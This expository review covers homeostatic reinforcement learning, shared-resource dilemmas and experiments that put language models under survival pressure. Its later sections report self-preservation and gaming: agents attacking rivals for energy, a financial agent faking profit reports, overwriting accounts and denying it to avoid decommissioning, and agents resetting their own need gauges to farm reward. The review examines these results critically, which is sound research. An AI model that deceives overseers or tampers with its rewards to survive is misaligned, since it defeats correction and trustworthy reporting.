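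An agent with a set point can still build reserves. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a signal preceded a drug that lowered the agent's temperature. The agent learned to start warming itself at the signal, which reduced the later drop. When the signal came without the drug, the agent's temperature rose above the set point. By the same logic, an agent that can predict a famine should overfill its stores beforehand.

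The theorem describes the best policy, but an agent has to survive long enough to learn it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and knew nothing about which actions were good. None strayed more than 61 units from the set point in 1,500 steps. But these agents could freely move their level up or down, and it never fell on its own. An agent whose level drops just from staying active may starve before it learns which actions provide food.

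### Simulated animals that learn to forage

Later researchers combined the theory with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the policy. Yoshida (2018) derived a reward from an agent's probability of surviving several steps ahead. His agents learned to eat food and avoid poison, using visual input in some environments. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared the homeostatic rewards that earlier studies had used and found that rewarding the fall in drive worked best.

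The 2024 study by Yoshida and colleagues used a four-legged body with eight joints in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. Each colour supplied a different nutrient. Both nutrient levels fell by 0.00015 per step, at 20 steps per second. An agent therefore needed a ball of each colour about every 33 seconds, and one that started at the set point and ate nothing would starve in about five and a half minutes. It could also die of overeating, which happened if either level rose above 1.

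The network received the body's posture and joint movements, the distances to nearby food and the two nutrient levels. It learned to control the joints, move around and pick up food, although the researchers didn't reward walking or approaching food. To help training, they did add small penalties for bad posture and for using the joint motors, so not quite all of the behaviour came from homeostasis.

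The researchers then changed how the body processed food but kept the reward the same. When the two nutrients were independent, agents chose the food they lacked. When a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, agents ate only when they were short of both. In a third version, the body ignored one nutrient. The total amounts agents ate in the three versions roughly matched three patterns biologists had observed in locusts.

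Yoshida and colleagues compared their agents with theoretical curves from that animal research. The match is evidence that homeostatic reward can produce animal-like foraging. The researchers did not train agents on a different kind of reward, so their results don't show whether a simpler one, such as a point per meal, would do as well.

In the tests, every ball contained the same mixture of nutrients, whatever its colour. When the mixture was mostly red nutrient, agents took in far more red nutrient than the theory predicted. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that agents short of blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do in training, even though those balls now held little blue nutrient.

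Some agents died during these tests, and the averages include only runs in which the agent survived for 8,000 steps. An agent can't live that long without eating, so the published curves cover only agents that foraged successfully.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews later extensions of this approach, including versions that use camera images and one that runs on a real robot. It also describes a design by Dulberg and colleagues that gives each need its own sub-agent. The sub-agents compete to choose the next action, which seems to make learning more efficient in complex environments. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests whether agents help one another when they can observe or share a partner's internal state.

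### Hunger and thirst in survival games

Games provide harder tests, though most reward something other than the agent's internal state. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. A player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, fights zombies and may eventually mine a diamond. The player's health depends on its food, water and energy, and fights can also reduce it.

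In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), an agent receives a reward of 1 for each of 22 achievements it unlocks. It also loses 0.1 for each point of health it loses and gains 0.1 for each point it recovers. A few achievements involve eating, drinking or sleeping, but each is rewarded only once per episode. After that, hunger, thirst and tiredness affect the reward only through health, and losing ten points of health reduces the reward by only as much as one achievement adds.

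Crafter's score is the geometric mean of the success rates on its 22 achievements, with 1 added to each percentage before averaging and subtracted from the result. An agent that always unlocks half of the achievements and never unlocks the rest therefore scores about 9%, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 50%.

In *Craftax* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues rewrote Crafter to run up to 250 times faster and extended it into a larger game, also called Craftax, with nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies. In November 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* reported that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward. In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* reported that, as far as its authors knew, trained algorithms had reached only the first four floors.

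Some later agents are designed to learn from less experience. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) describes an agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to predict what will happen. After one million steps, the agent reached a return of 7.09% and a score of 2.40%, both higher than earlier agents of this kind had achieved.

The agent in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) evidently has little trouble gathering common materials. After a billion training steps, it could collect one piece of wood almost every time and nine pieces 90% of the time, but it could collect a single sapphire or ruby only about 1% of the time.

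Neural MMO puts many agents in one world, where they forage and can fight. The original version, *Neural MMO* (2019), rewarded agents only for survival, giving them 1 point for each step they stayed alive. In *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020), agents start with 10 units each of food, water and health, and lose one unit of food and one of water per step. An agent that finds nothing begins to lose health after about ten steps. Agents recover health when their food and water are both above half the maximum.

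Water never runs out, but the forest tiles that supply food can be exhausted. In the 2019 version, an exhausted tile had a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each step, so regrowth took 40 steps on average. Agents therefore had to compete for food but not for water.

In *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023), agents score by completing tasks, and food and water only keep them alive to do so. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a contest on this kind of game, with 128 agents in each world. Its rankings therefore measure how well agents completed tasks rather than how long they survived.

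*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) removed death by starvation and rewarded agents whenever the lower of their two stores rose. The agents therefore had an upkeep objective but no risk of deactivation. The objective also had no set point, so an agent kept earning reward for as long as it could add to both stores.

### Agents that stay still

An agent may do nothing because no available action is worth the effort. In Keramati and Gutkin's basic model, internal levels change only through the agent's actions, so an agent at its set point can stay there forever by not moving. If its levels also fall while it is idle, it has a reason to act, but a penalty for movement can cancel that reason.

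The 2024 study's penalty for using the joint motors was 0.0005 times the sum of the squared torques. If full torque counts as 1 and an agent uses it on all eight joints during a 20-second walk to food, the penalty totals 1.6 points. A meal earns 9 points at a level of −0.5 but only 1 at −0.1, so an agent at −0.1 that considers only the immediate reward should wait until it is a little hungrier.

If the charge were ten times higher, the agent would lose 16 points on the walk and should wait until it reached −0.85, close to starvation. At twenty times the original charge, it would lose 32 points. A meal earns only 19 even at the point of starvation, so the agent would lie still until it died.

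The idle Cyber Rodent in the previous section is a documented case of the behaviour, though not clearly of this cause.

### Agents that gain by dying early

A designer might penalise an agent at every step by the size of its drive, instead of rewarding falls in drive. This can make dying better for the agent than meeting its needs, because death ends the penalties. Suppose an agent can do no better than hold its drive at 0.5, and it dies if its drive reaches 1. With γ = 0.99, its total discounted penalty is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 if it stays alive indefinitely, but 1 if it can die on the next step and does so.

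Rewarding the change in drive removes this incentive. An agent whose drive stays at 0.5 earns 0, while one that lets its drive rise to 1 and dies loses 0.5. More generally, an agent that keeps its drive below the fatal level always earns more total reward from changes in drive than it would by dying. A large enough penalty for something else, such as bad posture, could still make dying the more rewarding option.

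The closest experimental evidence is the 2021 comparison of rewards, in which rewarding reductions in drive worked best. That result fits the argument, but it does not show that agents trained on the other rewards died early to escape penalties.

### Meeting the signal without the need

An agent learns from a measurement of its needs, and the measurement can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. They model very tasty food by adding a bonus to the reward for eating it. In the meal example, a bonus of 2 would turn the full agent's loss of 1 into a gain of 1. The agent would then keep its level about 0.1 above the set point.

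An agent may also be able to change the measurement directly. Some people argue that homeostatic goals are safer than open-ended ones because an agent that has had enough gains nothing from extreme actions. The forum post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* makes this kind of argument. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this limit on what an agent can gain also stops it from exploiting the reward.

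Metoyer used small grid puzzles. In one, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The needs grew over time, and the agent earned reward for relieving them as well as for solving the puzzle. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero and earned them reward for the reduction.

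Agents learned to solve the puzzle in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. For a second puzzle, they learned to solve it in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

An agent could earn more reward by solving the puzzle than by giving up on it. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. By the same sum as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, an agent can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode, however often it resets them. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle at the growth rates used with the reset action. On every layout, resetting the needs once or twice and also solving the puzzle earned at least 1.46.

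The best policy would therefore have used the reset and still finished the task. The trained agents did not learn this policy, and their choices stayed close to random. Limiting what an agent could gain from tampering did not prevent tampering from disrupting its learning.

A charge of 0.1 per reset restored the task in every run. With a charge of 0.01, the agent solved the puzzle in only 3 of 20 runs.

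Some agents without the reset action found another exploit when their needs grew quickly. They repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve the need to pick things up, while their other two needs rose to the maximum. In one group, these agents averaged a total of −0.94, although solving the puzzle would have earned at least 0.97 on every layout.

Metoyer's agents could not die, so their mistakes only reduced their reward. A robot that could reset its own battery gauge might learn the same habit, but its battery would still run down.

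### Upkeep as the goal or as a means

*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* replaced Crafter's usual goals with a homeostatic reward. The agents learned to find food and water, attack enemies and build shelters. An agent trained on Crafter's achievements also has reason to do these things to stay alive, so we could learn little about either agent's reward by watching it eat.

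The two rewards should lead to different behaviour when survival and achievement conflict. An agent rewarded for achievements should risk its life for a diamond if it has little else left to unlock, while a homeostatic agent should ignore the diamond unless mining it helps to meet a need. If hunger, thirst and tiredness were switched off, the achievement agent would keep exploring, but a homeostatic agent at its set points would have no reason to do anything except avoid harm.

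The change in Neural MMO's scoring has a similar effect. Under the 2019 reward, an agent that had found a safe supply of food and water had no reason to go anywhere else. In the task-based version, it has to leave if its task is elsewhere.

Designers can also combine the two kinds of reward, as Metoyer did. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs solved the key-and-door puzzle with the task reward alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but with the reset action it fell to 1. The improvement seems to have come from the choice of needs, since picking up the key and opening the door are steps in the puzzle. When Metoyer controlled for these hints, the needs did not help agents explore.

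## Agents that can exhaust a shared resource

In Sugarscape, an emptied cell always grows back, so agents can't destroy their food supply. But fish stocks and forests regrow only from what is left. When several agents share such a resource, each keeps everything it takes but bears only part of the damage, so together they may exhaust it. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

### How taking slightly more empties a lake

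Suppose five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch what they want, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. In general, if the remaining stock grows by a factor of *g*:

largest sustainable catch = stock × (1 − 1/*g*)

Here *g* is 2, so a full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent. If each agent tries to take 11 instead, the lake is empty after four months:

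| Month | Stock at start | Catch | Left over | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

By then each agent has caught 39 tons. Taking 10 tons a month would have given it 40 by then and 120 by the end of the year.

An agent may still gain by taking more than its share. If one agent takes an extra ton from a full lake, 49 tons remain instead of 50, and the next month starts with 98. To refill the lake, the group must catch 48 tons that month instead of 50. If all five agents share that cut equally, each loses 0.4 tons. The agent that took the extra ton still gains 0.6 tons overall, but the group loses a ton. In a group of 64, that agent's share of the cut would be only about 0.03 tons.

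### Reinforcement learners in an apple orchard

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied competition for food in a two-player game called Gathering. An agent earns a point for each apple it collects. It can also fire a beam, which earns no points, but two hits remove its rival from the game for a set number of steps. Apples return after a fixed delay no matter how many the agents collect, so the agents can't exhaust the supply.

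After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often in versions where apples returned slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, an agent couldn't collect them all, so it gained nothing by removing its rival.

Agents that gave more weight to future reward fired more often, because the benefit of firing comes later, when the agent has the apples to itself. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more often. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. Neither agent needed resources to stay active, so the aggression came from competition for points, not from a risk of deactivation.

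Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a similar game in which agents could destroy the supply. An eaten apple's chance of returning at each step depended on how many apples remained within two cells of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowing per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
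| 5 or more | 10% |

If agents stripped a patch bare, it did not regrow until the game restarted after 1,000 steps. An agent that trained alone learned to harvest sustainably, but agents learning together went through three phases.

At first the agents wandered at random and ate the apples they came across, which left plenty to regrow. They got better at finding apples, and after about 900 games they were eating them all by roughly halfway through each game. At the low point they collected less than half as much as they had by wandering. From about game 1,500 they learned to fire a beam that removed a rival for 25 steps, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

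The recovery happened because some agents were out of the game at any moment, not because agents chose to eat less. With fewer of them eating, the apples could regrow fast enough. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the end of the game.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to guard a small territory, kept the apples there healthy and collected more than the others, who stripped most of the remaining map. Because it kept rivals out, it would get any apples that grew there later, so it had a reason to leave some unpicked so that more would grow. Walls that made territories easier to guard also made the agents' harvests more unequal. On a map with one especially rich area, the first agent to learn to exclude others stayed ahead permanently.

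The 2017 agents had small networks, learned only from their own apples and could not talk. Later researchers gave learners other ways to influence one another. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports that silly rules help agents learn to enforce norms and comply with them. According to *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), Jaques and colleagues (2019) showed that social influence between agents can raise the group's total reward. Researchers can now compare methods on *SocialJax* (2025), a shared set of such games. The 2017 collapse is therefore best read as a result about agents that learn independently, not about reinforcement learning in general.

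### GovSim: language models that share a lake

The lake in the worked example comes from GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test language models. Five agents that run on the same model choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. In a second scenario they graze sheep on a shared pasture, and in a third they run factories that pollute a shared river. All three scenarios use the same arithmetic, and the instructions avoid encouraging greed or cooperation.

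A run counts as surviving if the stock stays above 5 units for 12 months. "Survival" here refers to the resource, because the agents have no upkeep and cannot die.

Piatti and colleagues gave each model 15 runs, five per scenario. GPT-4o kept the stock going for a year in 8 runs, Claude-3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main results never did. Four of those eight took all 100 units in the first month of every run. Models did better with fish than with sheep or factories, perhaps because the fishing scenario has only one quantity to track.

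Communication helped the agents limit their use of the resource. When the researchers prevented the four most successful models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed to catch no more than the sustainable amount.

The researchers also tried universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, the stock then lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. But the stated amount was the sustainable threshold, which the researchers had already calculated, so the gain may come as much from help with arithmetic as from moral reasoning. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the sentence out of its version of GovSim because it supplies reasoning that the agents should do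 themselves.

Other tests suggest that the arithmetic was an obstacle. When a model had to choose a catch without group discussion, it chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that chose sustainable amounts more often also kept the stock going longer in the full game.

### Newer models and tighter supplies

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, found that cooperative groups of four agents using newer models, either GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini, sustained the stock for all 12 rounds of the original game in every run.

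The results are much worse when agents must pay upkeep from the shared stock. In a version by Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, each of five agents needs 7 units per round. An agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings leaves the game permanently. In some runs, agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and counted the runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

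| Supply | Final sustainable catch | Total upkeep | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Too little | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage covers 40 runs. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the improvement under ample supply could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). The effect of supply is far larger. In the tight condition, the plentiful early supply would have been just enough to cover everyone's upkeep if the agents had saved for later, but they rarely did.

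In the hardest condition, a full lake could eventually feed exactly four agents. Removing one member early could therefore have saved the others, and a group that did this still counted as a success. Agents often proposed laws to remove members but rarely passed them. Many of the proposals also went too far. Of the 118 that named whom to remove, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

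Rehm then kept the situation the same and varied how the ballot presented a removal. Agents approved the removal 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal on 91% of ballots with an added sentence about duty to the community, and on 2.5% of ballots with one about self-interest. The votes depended so much on presentation that they are weak evidence about any stable wish to survive.

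Giving groups a shared reserve of 100 units at the start raised the success rate in the hardest condition from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason at greater length raised the success rate by the same amount, but every successful group had removed at least one member.

### Slow overuse of an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave agents an upkeep objective. They told each of four agents to keep its own electricity supply going, and let all four draw on a shared reserve. Together the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round beyond what they could produce themselves. The reserve regrew by this rule:

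regrowth = *r* × stock × (1 − stock/capacity)

Under this rule, regrowth is slow when the reserve is nearly empty or nearly full, and fastest when it is half full. The researchers changed only *r*, which sets the speed, and kept the prompt and the agents' needs the same.

Groups using GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 almost always kept the reserve at least half full when peak regrowth was at least 11 kWh per round. When peak regrowth was 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 groups nearly emptied the reserve within 24 rounds. The GPT agents asked for only 4% more than peak regrowth over the first 12 rounds, yet all ten of their groups ran out, on average by round 20. The prompt alone did not cause the overuse, since groups almost always avoided it when regrowth was higher.

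The agents could have saved the reserve by switching off some of their flexible demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish planners would have done so if they gave enough weight to later rounds, so selfishness alone does not explain the collapse. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each have caused it. The agents could not talk or see one another's withdrawals. They also did not risk being deactivated, because the public grid covered any shortfall.

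More reasoning sharply reduced overuse by the Gemini groups but made no clear difference to the other two. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot. In the usual form of that game, an agent earns more in each round by keeping its money, so careful reasoning can lead it to contribute less. A fishing agent has more reason to hold back, because overfishing also reduces its own later catches.

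### Larger groups and elected leaders

The worked example suggests that restraint should be harder in large groups, where each agent bears less of the damage it causes. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write fixed strategies for sharing a resource, some for selfish users and some for public-spirited ones. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more.

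In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with public-spirited strategies, and total earnings were 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, those figures fell to 19% and 15%. The researchers think cooperation lasted in small groups because some happened to contain only cooperators, who earned enough that others copied them.

Leaders can help even without the power to enforce a limit. Faulkner and colleagues had GovSim agents elect a leader who proposed a policy and could see every agent's catch, but agents still chose how much to take. They report that elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6% and a measure of group welfare by 55.4%. Their resource was harder to manage than the original lake because it grew by a random factor between 1 and 3. If agents took half of a full stock, it would fail to recover fully about half the time.

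Most of these newer tests used smaller, cheaper models, so they leave open how well the strongest current models would manage a scarce resource.

### What restraint depends on

Perolat's agents learned over hundreds of games in which the apples ran out. An agent learned to leave apples uneaten when it was alone or could keep others away, because it would benefit from the regrowth. In an open group, agents mostly learned to remove their rivals.

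Language models in GovSim don't learn from one run to the next, so they have to foresee a collapse they haven't experienced. They do better when they can calculate the sustainable catch, agree on a limit, or follow one given in the prompt. A model's restraint can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues found that agents using GPT-4o-mini could reach a balance without guidance, but prompts that assigned them strategies sometimes led to constant conflict or the loss of the shared resource.

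A selfish agent is a problem for both kinds of system. The apple-eating agent with the beam could protect its own territory from eleven rivals, but it did not save the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues did not add a newcomer to a trained group, so we don't know whether the balance their agents reached would have lasted after a newcomer joined.

Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth that they had told to maximise its own profit. The number of surviving runs fell from 8 of 15 to 5, which could easily be chance, but the average catch per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

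Persuasion is less likely to work on an agent that keeps to a selfish plan. Kulshreshtha and colleagues made one agent in four follow an uncooperative strategy, which a separate program adjusted after each round. Groups that had always preserved the stock now usually lost it. An agent that took more than its fair share, often while sounding cooperative, did much more damage than one that only punished others for overuse. The other agents could object to what a greedy agent took, but they had nothing like the beam to stop it.

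## Language models told that they can die or be dismissed

In most of the fishing and grazing experiments, agents that used up the resource lost only future income. In other experiments, researchers tell a language model that it will die when its energy runs out, or that its employer will dismiss it after poor results. Neither threat is real, because the model continues to exist whatever happens in the simulation. These experiments therefore show how models respond to a description of survival pressure.

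### Sugarscape with language models

Masumori and Ikegami, in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid inspired by Sugarscape. Unlike Epstein and Axtell's foragers, these agents have no rule that makes them gather food. At each step, a language model receives a list of nearby food and agents, its energy level, any messages and its notes from the last three steps, and replies with an action. Staying still uses 1 unit of energy, moving uses 2 and reproducing uses 150. A food source supplies 50 units, enough for 25 moves.

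The prompt sets no goal, but it tells agents that they die if their energy drops below zero and that they can "attack and kill other agents" for energy. It also asks them to describe their "thoughts and feelings" before acting.

Agents foraged well when alone. All the models collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed food by coordinates as when it showed a map made of text characters. GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, enough to stand still for another 3,000 steps. Like Sugarscape's programmed foragers, it kept gathering long after it had enough, although it had little else to do.

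Masumori and Ikegami studied reproduction using only GPT-4o-mini, because growing populations made the experiment expensive, and switched off attacks and sharing. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough resources, while some built up larger reserves first. The researchers suggest that this reflects an intrinsic drive to reproduce. However, the prompt listed reproduction as one of six possible moves. An agent that had enough resources and picked moves at random would reproduce after about six steps on average, so the population growth alone is weak evidence of a drive.

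With attacks and sharing switched on and the population capped at 60, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1-mini agents rarely shared, and once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, they mostly stayed where they were.

### Two agents and no food

In the study's best-known trial, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent could last about 20 steps by standing still or 10 by moving. Killing the other agent could delay death but not prevent it. The agents didn't know that no food would appear, and many pairs searched for it together until both died.

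The researchers repeated the trial with one extra sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the percentage of trials with an attack or with sharing:

| Model | Attack | Sharing | Attack, "game" | Sharing, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
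| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami describe the results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts" and say that larger models were more aggressive.

There are too few trials to support much of this. The sharing averages confirm that each condition had only six. Claude Sonnet 4 shared 0.333 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is exactly what two acts of sharing in one trial and none in the other five would give. GPT-4o and the Gemini models therefore differ by only two trials.

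Larger models were not consistently more aggressive either. The table contains four pairs of a larger and a smaller model from the same developer. GPT-4o attacked more often than GPT-4o-mini, but in each of the other three pairs, both models attacked at the same rate under the default prompt.

An attack rate per trial can also make a rare choice look common, because agents could attack at every step. An agent with a 5% chance of attacking at each step would attack at least once in 64% of 20-step trials. The researchers found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack". But they did not run the trial without upkeep, so we don't know how often the same agents would attack if they didn't need energy.

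### Treasure behind poison

In another test, the researchers told agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one version, the route was safe. In the other, agents had to cross a poison area, and the researchers warned them in the prompt that anyone who stepped on it would die soon.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but in only a third of the poison trials. With six trials per model in each condition, their combined compliance fell from 18 of 18 to 6 of 18, which is very unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o-mini also complied in a third of the poison trials, but in only half of the safe ones. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial.

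Masumori and Ikegami interpret refusal to enter the poison as self-preservation overriding the task. But the three models that always entered it moved only 6.7 steps north on average, compared with about 14 on safe ground. If the treasure was equally far away in both versions, they died about halfway there. An agent that expected this would have had no reason to go, even if it cared only about the treasure. The researchers could separate the two explanations by letting agents reach the treasure before dying, since an agent that cared only about the task should then enter the poison.

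### A financial agent that fears dismissal

In *Survive at All Costs*, an agent called FinBot-7 risks losing its job rather than dying. It reads a company's accounts and reports the annual profit to the board. Its prompt says that if the company makes consecutive losses, the board will decommission it and buy a replacement from another company. The company makes a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three.

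The researchers ran each of four models five times. The table shows how many runs contained a false report:

| Year | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (profit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 (profit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 (loss) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 (loss) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 (loss) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The company lost about $4.6 million in 2024, but in the published examples the agents reported profits of $11,000 to $1.4 million. They also overwrote the original accounts in 23 of the 31 cases in which they gave a false report. When the researchers asked about the changes, GLM-4.5 admitted making them, while the other three models denied making any.

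These agents used tools to take harmful actions, which is more serious than only producing alarming text. But the prompt also included a method for deceiving the board. According to a note marked as a secret, the board would compare each report with the raw data, but nobody would monitor changes to that data. An agent could work out from this that a false report would need altered accounts to match. In 2020, a profitable year, DeepSeek-V3.1 was already reasoning that it did not need to manipulate the data.

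The prompt included the threat of dismissal in every year, so the experiment compares profitable years with loss-making ones but has no agent whose job was safe. An agent might also hide losses because it thinks its job is to please the board. Running the same three bad years with the agent's job guaranteed would test this.

After a warning that unfair conduct would also lead to dismissal, GLM-4.5 stopped faking reports, but Qwen3-235B still faked them in one of five runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 in four and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five.

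### SurvivalBench and "inner" choices

The same researchers built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 written scenarios that combine 20 fields of work, 10 roles for an AI system and 5 crises, such as a better competitor or a bankrupt owner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the scenarios, and the researchers revised the 15.6% that human checkers rejected. In each scenario, the system can make a lawful choice that may lead to its shutdown or a harmful choice that keeps it running.

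The prompt asks for two answers, one based on "superficial thoughts" for users to see and one based on "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. The researchers tested 20 models. These results are percentages of all scenarios:

| Model | Harmful choice, shown to users | Harmful choice, "inner" | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9 | 92.7 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 2.7 | 68.2 | 17.8 |
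| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3 | 56.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 25.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 | 0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.6 |

*Survive at All Costs* concludes that many models hide risky intentions behind harmless answers. It also points out that some of the safest scores come mainly from refusals, which don't show what those models would do if they had to choose.

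However, the "inner" answer is just more text that the prompt requested. Asking for a secret answer right after a respectable public one may lead a model to write something different. Qwen3-30B-Thinking also gave different public and secret answers, but the secret one was usually safer.

Another test in the same study supports this explanation. When the researchers asked three small models for a single choice, Qwen3-8B chose the harmful option in 8.2% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 4.1% and a small DeepSeek model in 6.3%. When asked for both an "inner" answer and an answer for users, the models had chosen it in 25.8%, 45.9% and 14.0% of their inner answers, and even their answers for users had been riskier than the single choices. Asking for two answers seems to have created much of the risk that the researchers were trying to detect.

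The researchers also removed the options from 50 scenarios and asked five models to write their own plans. Between 70% and 94% of cases contained risky behaviour, so the models did not need a harmful option to copy. But the researchers also asked for inner thoughts in this prompt.

### A self-preservation direction inside the model

A language model's internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. To look for a pattern linked to self-preservation, the researchers told models to answer questions in a way that expressed this trait or its opposite, then used the difference between the resulting internal states to define a direction. In all three small models, harmful choices lay further along this direction than safe ones.

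The researchers then added or subtracted the direction while the models wrote, a method called steering:

| Model | Harmful choices, direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 8.8% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Small DeepSeek model | 6.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% |

The direction clearly affected Qwen3-8B's choices, but the other two models' choices shifted by little more than a percentage point. Stronger steering made Qwen3-8B repeat itself endlessly in many of its answers.

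Even a strong effect would not show that a model has a lasting wish to survive. Any model that can write convincingly about a character who fears death needs some internal representation of that fear, and strengthening that representation should make such characters more likely to appear.

Adding a reminder to the prompt had a larger effect than steering. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4% when it was told that its mission mattered most and that it could no longer help anyone once shut down. This fits Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect itself for the sake of another goal. But the reminder also referred to a shut-down system as a "useless entity", so the appeal to the mission may not explain the whole increase.

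### Food and power shared with simulated humans

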